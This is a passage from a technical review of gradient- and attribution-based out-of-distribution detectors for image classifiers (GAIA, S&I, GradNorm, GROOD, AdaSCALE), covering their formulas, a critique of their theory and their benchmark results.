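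The exact zeros probably come from ReLU, though the paper doesn't identify their source. The gradient at a ReLU's input is exactly zero when that input is negative. The supplement lists 36 layers for ResNet34, the same as its number of convolutions, and the output of each convolution leads into a ReLU. If GAIA-Z takes its gradients at those outputs, it largely measures the share of units that are active, and zero-deflation means that unfamiliar images activate more of them.

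### GAIA-A: averaging channels

GAIA-A starts from Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by its average gradient, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part. Chen and colleagues took a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared these weights for CIFAR-10 images and for house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The house numbers produced noisier weights with more outliers. The weights were around a hundredth in the first of the network's four blocks and up to several tenths in the last.

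The two versions of GAIA can rank two channels differently. A channel with gradients of 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3 has a higher density than one with gradients of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 (1 versus 0.25), but a lower average (0 versus 0.2).

GAIA-A also looks beyond the predicted class. It splits the network at its last feature map and computes two kinds of gradient. The inner gradient measures how the values in that map, added together, respond to a channel in an earlier layer. The output gradient measures how the log-probabilities of all the classes, added together, respond to the last map. The value for each channel is then

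|average inner gradient| / √|average output gradient|

and GAIA-A combines these values in the same way as GAIA-Z combines densities. If two channels have average inner gradients of 0.2 and −0.1 and the average output gradient is 0.04, the values are 1 and 0.5 and the score is about 1.12. If the output gradient is 0.25, the same inner gradients give a score of only 0.45. (The supplement writes the formula differently and averages the gradients' absolute values. Gradients of 0.3 and −0.3 would then average 0.3 instead of 0, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the published code.)

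GAIA-A's output gradient also compares the prediction with equal class probabilities. For C classes, the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to the logit of class c is 1 − C × p_c, where p_c is the probability of that class. Equal probabilities give zero for every class, while the three-class prediction from the first section (84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%) gives −1.53, 0.66 and 0.87. FRInGe uses the same target for its reference image, and GradNorm, a detector that uses gradients with respect to the weights, makes the same comparison. A prediction close to equal probabilities shrinks the denominator and raises GAIA-A's score.

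### Where the zero reference enters

Chen and colleagues justify their two signals with a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value at one point from its derivatives at another. Write z for the features of a layer when the network receives the image. The expansion starts at these features and predicts what the class logit S_c would be if all of them were zero:

S_c(0) = S_c(z) − Σ zᵢ × ∂S_c(z)/∂zᵢ + terms of second and higher order + remainder

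The zero in S_c(0) is GAIA's zero reference, a layer whose activations are all zero, not a black image. Each layer has its own zero reference because the biases still activate the next layer when one layer's activations are set to zero. For ResNet34, the theory therefore involves 36 references, each with its own logit.

The published formula has a plus sign in front of the first sum, where it should have a minus sign. For the function S = 3z at z = 2, the published version gives 12 at zero, but the true value is 0. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023), the source of the theory, has the minus sign. The error does not affect the argument that follows, which concerns only terms equal to zero.

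A larger difference between the two papers is where they take the derivatives. Deng and colleagues express fourteen attribution methods as different ways of dividing up the terms of a Taylor expansion. Some terms involve a single variable, and others involve several variables acting together. They usually expand around the reference, whereas Chen and colleagues expand around the input. (Deng and colleagues do this too, but only for gradient times input.)

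Deng and colleagues use a toy model of a study room, with the score 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. The score's derivative with respect to the desk is 2 × lamp × book, which is 2 in a room with all three objects but 0 at the zero reference, because the lamp and the book are absent. All three objects have non-zero derivatives in the full room, but only the book does at the reference.

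GAIA could not use gradients taken at the reference, because a layer of zeros is the same for every image. The gradients there would depend on the class but not on the image, so GAIA-Z would give the same score to every image that the network assigned to the same class.

GAIA's derivatives are evaluated at the input, so changing the reference would not change its score. For example, three features might have values 0.5, 3 and 1 and gradients 2, 0 and −1. With a zero reference, their first-order contributions (gradient times difference from the reference) are 1, 0 and −1. With a reference of (0.5, 0, 2), they are 0, 0 and 1. GAIA-Z counts two non-zero gradients out of three in both cases. A detector that counted non-zero contributions would find two with the first reference and one with the second.

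GAIA-A doesn't depend on the zero reference either. Grad-CAM's implicit zero reference comes from multiplying gradients by features, and GAIA-A drops the features. The supplement presents this as a deliberate choice, made because earlier work on detection had studied features widely and attribution gradients very little.

*GradPCA* (2025), a later detection paper, blurs this distinction by describing GAIA as analysing disruptions in attribution maps such as saliency and integrated gradients. Saliency is close to what GAIA uses, since it consists of plain gradients, but integrated gradients is not, because GAIA never follows a path from a reference. Replacing GAIA's gradients with IG's path averages would make the score depend on the reference. It would also remove many of the zeros, as it does in the single-input ReLU network from the second section.

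### What the theory proves about zeros

The link between zero gradients and attribution rests on the paper's Proposition 1, which states that a feature's attribution is zero if the derivative with respect to that feature is zero "throughout the analysis". The proof assumes that the derivative is zero everywhere. The feature then has no effect, so every Taylor term that contains it vanishes and the result holds for any reference.

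GAIA-Z checks the derivative at only one point, and a gradient of zero there doesn't show that the feature is unimportant. In the single-input ReLU network, the input of 2 has a zero gradient but accounts for the whole output of 1. All the higher derivatives at that point are zero too, so the expansion gives an output of 1 at the zero reference, where the true output is 0. The entire contribution is in the remainder, which the paper's general formula for attributions leaves out.

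Deng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Taylor expansion doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because ReLU isn't differentiable at its kink. They suggest studying networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, to gain insight into ReLU networks. But GAIA-Z needs flat regions, and softplus has none because its slope is never exactly zero. In a softplus network, nearly every density would be 1 for every image, so GAIA-Z could not distinguish between images.

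The proposition also establishes only that zero gradients imply zero attribution, not the converse. To explain zero-deflation, Chen and colleagues would need to show that unfamiliar images produce more non-zero gradients and that these lead to more non-zero attributions. They observed the additional non-zero gradients in their experiments but did not derive them from the theory. Those gradients may not lead to more non-zero attributions, because a feature that equals its reference value gets no first-order contribution, whatever its gradient. Many features are exactly zero after a ReLU and therefore equal the reference.

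Chen and colleagues also appeal to the null-player axiom, a relative of the Dummy axiom, which gives zero attribution to a feature whose removal never changes the output. The meaning of "removal" depends on the reference. In the single-input network, the input of 2 is a null player with a reference of 1.5 but not with a reference of 0, and GAIA-Z records a zero gradient in both cases.

GAIA can still be a good detector, because a count can separate two groups of images even if nobody has derived why. The evidence for GAIA comes from the experiments.

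### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested GAIA on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For the CIFAR networks, they took the OOD images from SVHN, TinyImageNet, LSUN, Places and Textures, which cover house numbers, objects, scenes and surfaces. For ImageNet, they used iNaturalist, SUN (another collection of scenes), Places and Textures. The table compares the average FPR95 of both versions of GAIA with that of the best of the nine earlier detectors they tested.

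| Training data and network | Best earlier detector | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 26.36% (ASH) | 3.26% | 12.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 37.09% (ODIN) | 17.96% | 18.78% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 74.51% (ReAct) | 29.10% | 68.97% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 66.13% (KNN) | 38.63% | 36.29% |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 32.18% (ASH) | 52.92% | 37.42% |

*GAIA* reports in its abstract that the method reduces FPR95 "by 23.10%" on CIFAR-10 and by 45.41% on CIFAR-100. These are percentage points, from 26.36 to 3.26 and from 74.51 to 29.10, both on ResNet34. The relative reductions are about 88% and 61%. The third headline figure, 17.28 on ImageNet, is also in percentage points and compares GAIA-A with GradNorm, which had an FPR95 of 54.70%, so the relative reduction is about 32%. Two other competitors did better than GAIA-A on ImageNet. They were ASH, which removes or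 simplifies part of a network's activations, and RankFeat (36.80%), which removes the dominant component of its features. Chen and colleagues object that ASH depends heavily on careful tuning.

The researchers trained five ResNet34 networks from different random seeds to see how much the CIFAR results vary between training runs. GAIA-Z varied by 1.39 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.36 on CIFAR-100, far less than its lead over the earlier detectors. GAIA-A varied by 3.13 points on CIFAR-100, where its lead over ReAct was only 5.54 points.

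On the CIFAR benchmarks, GAIA-Z performed worst on TinyImageNet, whose photographs of objects are probably the most similar to CIFAR's. With a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 63.85% on TinyImageNet, compared with 15.73% to 33.33% on the other four datasets. With a WideResNet40 trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 on TinyImageNet was 87.06%, worse than eight of the nine earlier detectors. The benchmarks don't include the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

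GAIA users have to choose which layers to read, although Chen and colleagues call the method free of hyperparameters. For the main ImageNet results, they used only the last block. With all four blocks, GAIA-A's FPR95 rises from 37.42% to 42.38%, still lower than GradNorm's. The square root in GAIA-A's denominator matters more. Removing it raises the FPR95 to 48.18%, and replacing it with a square raises it to 62.34%. Because these comparisons use the same OOD datasets as the main results, the best settings may look slightly better than they would on new data.

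GAIA is slow for single images but not for batches. On a CIFAR network, GAIA-Z took 35.59 milliseconds for one image, compared with 5.10 for reading off the top softmax probability. In batches of 128, the times per image fell to 0.52 and 0.24 milliseconds. Batching works because each image has its own attribution gradients, whereas the usual backward pass sums weight gradients across the batch. The researchers therefore ran GradNorm, which uses weight gradients, on one image at a time, and it took 25.32 milliseconds per image.

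In *Splitting & Integrating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that non-zero gradients don't clearly separate ID from OOD images, particularly when random noise disturbs the ID images. However, their own detector, S&I, has almost the same average FPR95 as GAIA on CIFAR-100 with ResNet34 (29.05%) and on ImageNet (37.31%).

### Why the better version changes

The paper doesn't explain why GAIA-Z leads on CIFAR and GAIA-A on ImageNet, but its results narrow down the possible explanations. The pattern in the headline figures also doesn't hold for every network. On CIFAR-100, switching from ResNet34 to WideResNet40 cuts GAIA-A's FPR95 from 68.97% to 36.29% and puts it slightly ahead of GAIA-Z. Both networks are trained on the same images with the same number of classes, so changing the network alone can reverse the order.

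The ImageNet average also hides an uneven result for GAIA-Z.

| OOD images for ImageNet | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | GradNorm | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 65.09% | 29.47% | 50.03% | 22.22% |
| SUN | 64.23% | 31.24% | 46.48% | 35.43% |
| Places | 71.02% | 48.55% | 60.86% | 47.73% |
| Textures | 11.32% | 40.41% | 61.42% | 23.33% |

GAIA-Z had the lowest FPR95 of any detector on Textures but was worse than GradNorm on the other three datasets. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that a close-up of a surface fills the frame with pattern and so activates units at more positions than usual, while photographs of nature and scenes look more like ImageNet photographs.

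Another clue is how GAIA's average FPR95 changes when it uses only some of the network's blocks. The table shows the results for ResNet34 on CIFAR and BiT-S on ImageNet.

| Blocks used | CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z | CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z | ImageNet, GAIA-Z | ImageNet, GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.17% | 44.18% | 73.28% | 63.34% |
| 4 | 6.42% | 49.97% | 52.92% | 37.42% |
| 3 and 4 | 3.55% | 27.86% | 58.39% | 41.91% |
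| All | 3.26% | 29.05% | 63.28% | 42.38% |

With block 4 alone, GAIA-Z does about as badly on CIFAR-100 as on ImageNet. Adding block 3 cuts its FPR95 by 22 points on CIFAR-100 but raises it by more than 5 on ImageNet. Much of GAIA-Z's success on CIFAR-100 therefore depends on useful zeros in the third block, which BiT-S seems to lack. BiT-S is much deeper, with 101 layers, and uses group normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from the image. This rescaling can spread gradients to units that would otherwise have none, so some exact zeros may disappear, depending on where the program reads the gradients.

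GAIA-A's success on ImageNet depends on combining its two components. The inner gradients alone gave an average FPR95 of 56.72% and the output gradients alone 67.02%, both worse than GAIA-Z's 52.92%. Dividing one by the other lowered the average to 37.42%. Using channel averages for the predicted class only, the closest equivalent to what GAIA-Z does, gave 70.99%. The output gradients may be more informative with a thousand classes than with ten, but the paper reports no such breakdown for CIFAR.

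Chen and colleagues report that both versions do worse on vision transformers, citing how these networks encode position and the lack of attribution methods suited to them. GAIA-Z has the more basic problem that there are hardly any zeros to count, because standard vision transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose slope is almost never exactly zero.

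## Out-of-distribution detectors that use other references

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 detector, S&I, collects attribution gradients along a path from an adversarial example to the image, so changing the starting point can change its score. GAIA's zero reference, by contrast, appears only in the theory. Other detectors compare the network's response with equal class probabilities, with an artificial set of features that represents "unfamiliar", or with its response to a slightly altered copy of the image.

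### An adversarial example as the reference

Zhang and colleagues object that noise in the ID images makes GAIA's non-zero gradients a poor signal. The way ReLU works suggests how this could happen. Suppose a channel has 16 positions and a familiar photograph activates four of them, which gives GAIA-Z a density of 0.25. If slight noise pushes eight inactive positions just above zero, the density rises to 0.75, the same as for an unfamiliar image in the earlier example. GAIA-Z counts every non-zero gradient in full, even if the new responses are tiny.

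S&I splits the network's intermediate layers and updates adversarial examples layer by layer. It then integrates each layer's attribution gradients along the path from the adversarial examples to the actual input. The starting point of the path affects the result. In the single-input ReLU network, the average gradient is zero along a path from 1.5 to 2 but 1/3 along a path from 0.5 to 2, which crosses the part where the output rises.

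An adversarial reference is almost identical to the image, so the gradients along the path between them describe how the network behaves very close to the image, not how the image differs from an empty one. These gradients could still help with detection if their directions are consistent around familiar images and conflict around unfamiliar ones.

A realistic in-distribution counterpart would keep less of the image. A generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has no otters, might turn a photo of an otter into a cat in the same pose, in front of the same river. A large difference between the two pictures would suggest that the original is out of distribution. The detector could miss the otter if the generator reproduced it faithfully, and could wrongly flag familiar photos if the generator altered them too.

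The table compares S&I's average FPR95 with the figures that *GAIA* reports for its two versions (lower is better).

| Training data and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | S&I |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 29.10% | 68.97% | 29.05% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 38.63% | 36.29% | 38.61% |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 52.92% | 37.42% | 37.31% |

S&I beats the better version of GAIA by 0.05 points on ResNet34 and 0.11 on ImageNet, but is 2.32 points worse on WideResNet40. The two leads are far smaller than GAIA-Z's variation between training runs, so they mean little. An advantage of S&I is that it does about as well as GAIA-Z on ResNet34 and GAIA-A on ImageNet, so the user doesn't have to choose between the two GAIA versions. But these averages provide no evidence that an adversarial reference improves on the best GAIA result. They also don't show whether S&I handles noisy ID images better, which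 was the reason for developing it.

### Equal class probabilities

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduces GradNorm, which compares the network's prediction with one that gives every class the same probability. GradNorm measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. It then computes the gradient of this divergence with respect to the network's weights and uses the gradient's size as its score, which tends to be larger for in-distribution images.

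With the weights of the last layer and the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the score has a simple form. Write h_j for the features that enter the last layer, p_c for the class probabilities and C for the number of classes. The gradient for the weight between feature j and class c is h_j × (p_c − 1/C), so

score = (sum of |h_j| over all features) × (sum of |p_c − 1/C| over all classes)

Suppose the absolute values of the features sum to 3. For the three-class prediction from the first section (84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%), the second factor is about 1.02 and the score is 3.06. For a nearly undecided prediction of 40%, 30% and 30%, the second factor is 0.13 and the score is 0.4.

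GradNorm's reference is a list of probabilities, so it keeps no image content. Unlike FRInGe, GradNorm doesn't have to find an image that produces those probabilities. The first factor of its score also uses a zero reference, since it is the distance between the image's features and a layer of zeros. An image with weak features therefore gets a low score even if the prediction is confident.

The comparison with equal probabilities makes GradNorm tolerant of confusion between similar classes. If a prediction is split evenly among k of the C classes, the second factor is 2 × (1 − k/C). With a thousand classes, it is 1.998 when the model assigns all the probability to one breed of dog and 1.996 when it splits the probability evenly between two. The top softmax probability, the simple score from the first section, would fall from 100% to 50% and could wrongly flag the dog as unfamiliar.

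*Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) also places the reference at the output. Training computes gradients from the error against the correct label, which nobody knows for a new image. The researchers replace it with a "confounding label", a kind of label the network never saw during training, and use the resulting gradients to detect both OOD inputs and adversarial examples.

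### An artificial prototype for unfamiliar images

El Araby, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *GROOD*, place the reference among the network's features. They build on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to gather closely around their average late in training. GROOD computes this average, called a prototype, for every class and adds one more prototype to represent OOD images. It then proceeds as follows:

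1. Compute the image's penultimate-layer features, h, and their distance to every prototype.
2. Treat the negative distances as logits and apply softmax, which gives a probability for each class and a probability p_ood for the OOD prototype.
3. Compute the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the OOD prototype.
4. Find the distance from this gradient to the nearest gradient of any training image, and use it as the score. A larger distance means a more unusual image.

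The gradient has an exact formula. If r is the OOD prototype, then

gradient = p_ood × (h − r) / ‖h − r‖

The gradient has length p_ood and points from the prototype towards the image's features. Unlike IG, which differentiates with respect to the image, GROOD differentiates with respect to the reference.

For example, suppose there is only one feature, with class prototypes at 0 and 10 and the OOD prototype at 5. A training image at 0 has a gradient of −0.007. A new image at 1 has a gradient of −0.047 and a score of 0.04, while an image at 4 has a gradient of −0.95 and a score of 0.94. But an image at −20 has the same gradient as the training image at 0, because it is also five units nearer to the first class than to the OOD prototype. Its score is zero, even though no training image is near it. More generally, GROOD can miss an unfamiliar image if its features are much closer to some class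 than to the OOD prototype, so detection depends on where that prototype is.

By default, El Araby and colleagues make the OOD prototype from training images. They blend each image's early-layer features equally with the average features of its second most likely class, run the result through the rest of the network, and average the outputs. This average doesn't correspond to any single image. It keeps a lot of familiar content, but that content is ambiguous between classes.

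They also tried other ways of making the prototype, which allows a comparison that the S&I averages can't provide. The table shows AUROC in per cent (higher is better), for near-OOD and then far-OOD images. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Source of the OOD prototype | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended training images | 91.2 / 93.8 | 78.9 / 84.4 | 83.4 / 92.2 | 78.9 / 94.8 |
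| Corrupted CIFAR photographs | 90.6 / 93.9 | 80.3 / 81.4 | 83.9 / 92.6 | 83.5 / 94.6 |
| 100 real OOD images | 91.0 / 94.2 | 80.9 / 80.7 | 81.9 / 94.8 | 78.1 / 96.2 |
| Uniform noise | 90.9 / 94.1 | 77.3 / 84.5 | 82.8 / 94.5 | 75.2 / 94.6 |
| Average of the class prototypes | 88.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 81.4 | 82.3 / 92.9 | 71.3 / 82.2 |

The choice of reference mattered most on ImageNet, the largest task, where the gap between the best and worst prototype was 12 points for near-OOD images and 14 for far-OOD ones. On the other three datasets, the gap was never more than 4 points. The difference may come from the number of classes, the image resolution or the network, which was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the others. Photographic content alone doesn't explain it, because ImageNet-200 contains the same kind of photographs and shows only a small gap.

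Another possible reason is that ImageNet images are clustered less closely around their class prototypes. Assigning each image to the nearest class prototype was almost as accurate as the network's usual output on CIFAR-10 (95.0% compared with 95.1%), but less accurate on ImageNet (71.4% compared with 76.2%).

The corrupted photographs gave the best near-OOD result on ImageNet. El Araby and colleagues call this reference "ID-corrupted", but for ImageNet they used corrupted CIFAR-100 images rather than corrupted ImageNet images. They don't explain why this reference worked so well.

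The best reference also depends on which unfamiliar images the detector will meet. When the researchers made the prototype from 100 images of the same OOD dataset being tested, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose to 91.0%. A general prototype made from several other OOD datasets reached only 79.0%, about the same as the blended training images. Users rarely know in advance what unfamiliar images will look like, so 91.0% is more of an upper limit than a realistic expectation.

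Some networks learn from blended features during training, so blends are familiar to them. For such a network, El Araby and colleagues used the average of the class prototypes instead, and reached 81.1% for near-OOD and 80.3% for far-OOD images on CIFAR-100.

### Whether detection needs gradients or attribution

GradNorm's formula contains only features and probabilities that the network computes in an ordinary forward pass, so this version of the score doesn't require backpropagation. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) questioned the need for gradients more generally. They analysed which components make gradient-based detectors work, and proposed a detector without gradients that was more accurate and faster than earlier methods.

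On CIFAR-10, the distance to a prototype made from noise gave a near-OOD AUROC of 79.9%, while GROOD's gradients from a noise prototype gave 88.1%. (The 90.9% in the table comes from a version that kept only the noise images least familiar to the network, which may explain the difference.) El Araby and colleagues take the gain over plain distance as evidence that gradients carry more information, but it may come from the distances to all the class prototypes, which p_ood also depends on and the plain distance ignores. With the blended prototype, the length of the gradient alone gave 89.4% and the full method 91.2%. That length is a probability, so most of the performance is available without computing gradients.

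GAIA-Z would be easy to test in a similar way, by checking whether counting active ReLU units in the forward pass gives nearly the same score. GAIA-A would be harder to replace because its inner gradients depend on the weights of many layers.

*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) provides a more direct test of attribution because its detector uses attribution to choose which parts of an image to alter. Regmi found that slight alterations change a network's strongest features more for OOD images than for ID images. The reference is a copy of the image with 5% of its channel values changed, so it keeps almost all the content. AdaSCALE changes the values where the predicted class's logit has the smallest gradients, then measures how much the top 1% of features change.

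This movement is a weak signal alone, with a near-OOD FPR95 of about 80% on ImageNet. AdaSCALE uses it to adjust an existing detector, SCALE, which multiplies the features by a factor based on

r = sum of all features / sum of the strongest features

If the features are 6, 2, 1 and 1, r is 10/6 (1.67) when only the largest counts as "strongest" and 10/8 (1.25) when the top two do. SCALE counts the same percentage of features as strongest for every image. AdaSCALE counts a smaller percentage for images that seem familiar, which increases their factor and moves their scores further from those of unfamiliar images.

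Regmi varied the choice of values to alter, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows FPR95, where lower is better.

| Values altered | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (SCALE) | 67.76% | 21.44% |
| 5%, smallest attributions | 58.97% | 17.84% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 59.97% | 18.14% |
| 5%, largest attributions | 67.31% | 21.24% |
| All | 67.37% | 22.93% |

Altering random values worked almost as well as altering those with the smallest attributions, while altering those with the largest attributions removed nearly all of the improvement over SCALE. The attributions therefore contain some information. But AdaSCALE only needs to avoid altering too many influential values, and a random selection of 5% mostly does that. Random selection is also faster, taking 1.56 times as long as SCALE, compared with 2.91 times for selection by attribution.

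Attribution may be more useful for making artificial OOD images to train with. Regmi (2026), in *Image based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, reports that adding gradient attributions to ID images produced effective OOD examples, but subtracting them did not. However, shuffling pixels also worked well, and it requires no attribution.

### Results on convolutional networks and transformers

El Araby and colleagues also tested several detectors on the OpenOOD benchmarks. The table shows AUROC in per cent for near-OOD and then far-OOD images. KNN is a nearest-neighbour detector that uses no gradients.

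| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 | 74.1 / 90.6 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 / 57.6 | 70.1 / 69.1 | 73.0 / 90.3 | 39.3 / 41.8 |
| GAIA | 85.1 / 92.1 | 70.8 / 86.2 | 67.0 / 90.2 | not reported |
| GROOD | 91.2 / 93.8 | 78.9 / 84.4 | 78.9 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 90.8 |

GAIA did well on far-OOD images, with the highest AUROC of any detector in the study for CIFAR-100. El Araby and colleagues nevertheless describe GROOD's lower figure as the state of the art. GAIA did much worse on near-OOD images, and its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10. *GAIA* had reported far more stable results, but with a different measure and easier OOD images.

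GradNorm was barely better than chance on CIFAR-10 but competitive on far-OOD images for ImageNet. On the vision transformer, its AUROC was below 50%, so OOD images tended to have larger gradients than ID images, the opposite of what the method relies on.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (November 2025), Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found almost the reverse for transformers. They tested about twenty detectors on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes. They ranked the detectors in each test and identified groups whose ranks did not differ significantly, so that a tiny lead would not produce a single winner.

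On VGG-13, logit-based scores did well for near-OOD images, and scores based on distances and directions in feature space did better for more distant ones. On the transformer, GradNorm was among the detectors that most consistently reached the top group. It also improved as the number of classes grew, which fits its tolerance of ties between similar classes. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier suggest a different reason, that more classes create tighter decision regions in which gradients are more informative.

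Several differences could explain the conflict over GradNorm. El Araby and colleagues used a transformer trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, while Claros Olivares and Brockmeier fine-tuned theirs on at most 200 classes. The 2025 comparison tuned the detectors' settings on validation data, left out ID images that the network had misclassified, and used a different performance measure. It also tested versions of the detectors that first reduce the image's features to the main ways in which images of the predicted class differ from that class's average. This helped GradNorm in particular. The class average serves as another reference here and may have corrected a problem with GradNorm's implicit comparison with zero.

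Claros Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network has learned matter more than the detector's formula. Their two networks differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which difference made GradNorm work better on the transformer. Because GradNorm was the only gradient-based detector they included, their results also don't show how well detectors based on attribution gradients, such as GAIA and S&I, work on transformers.
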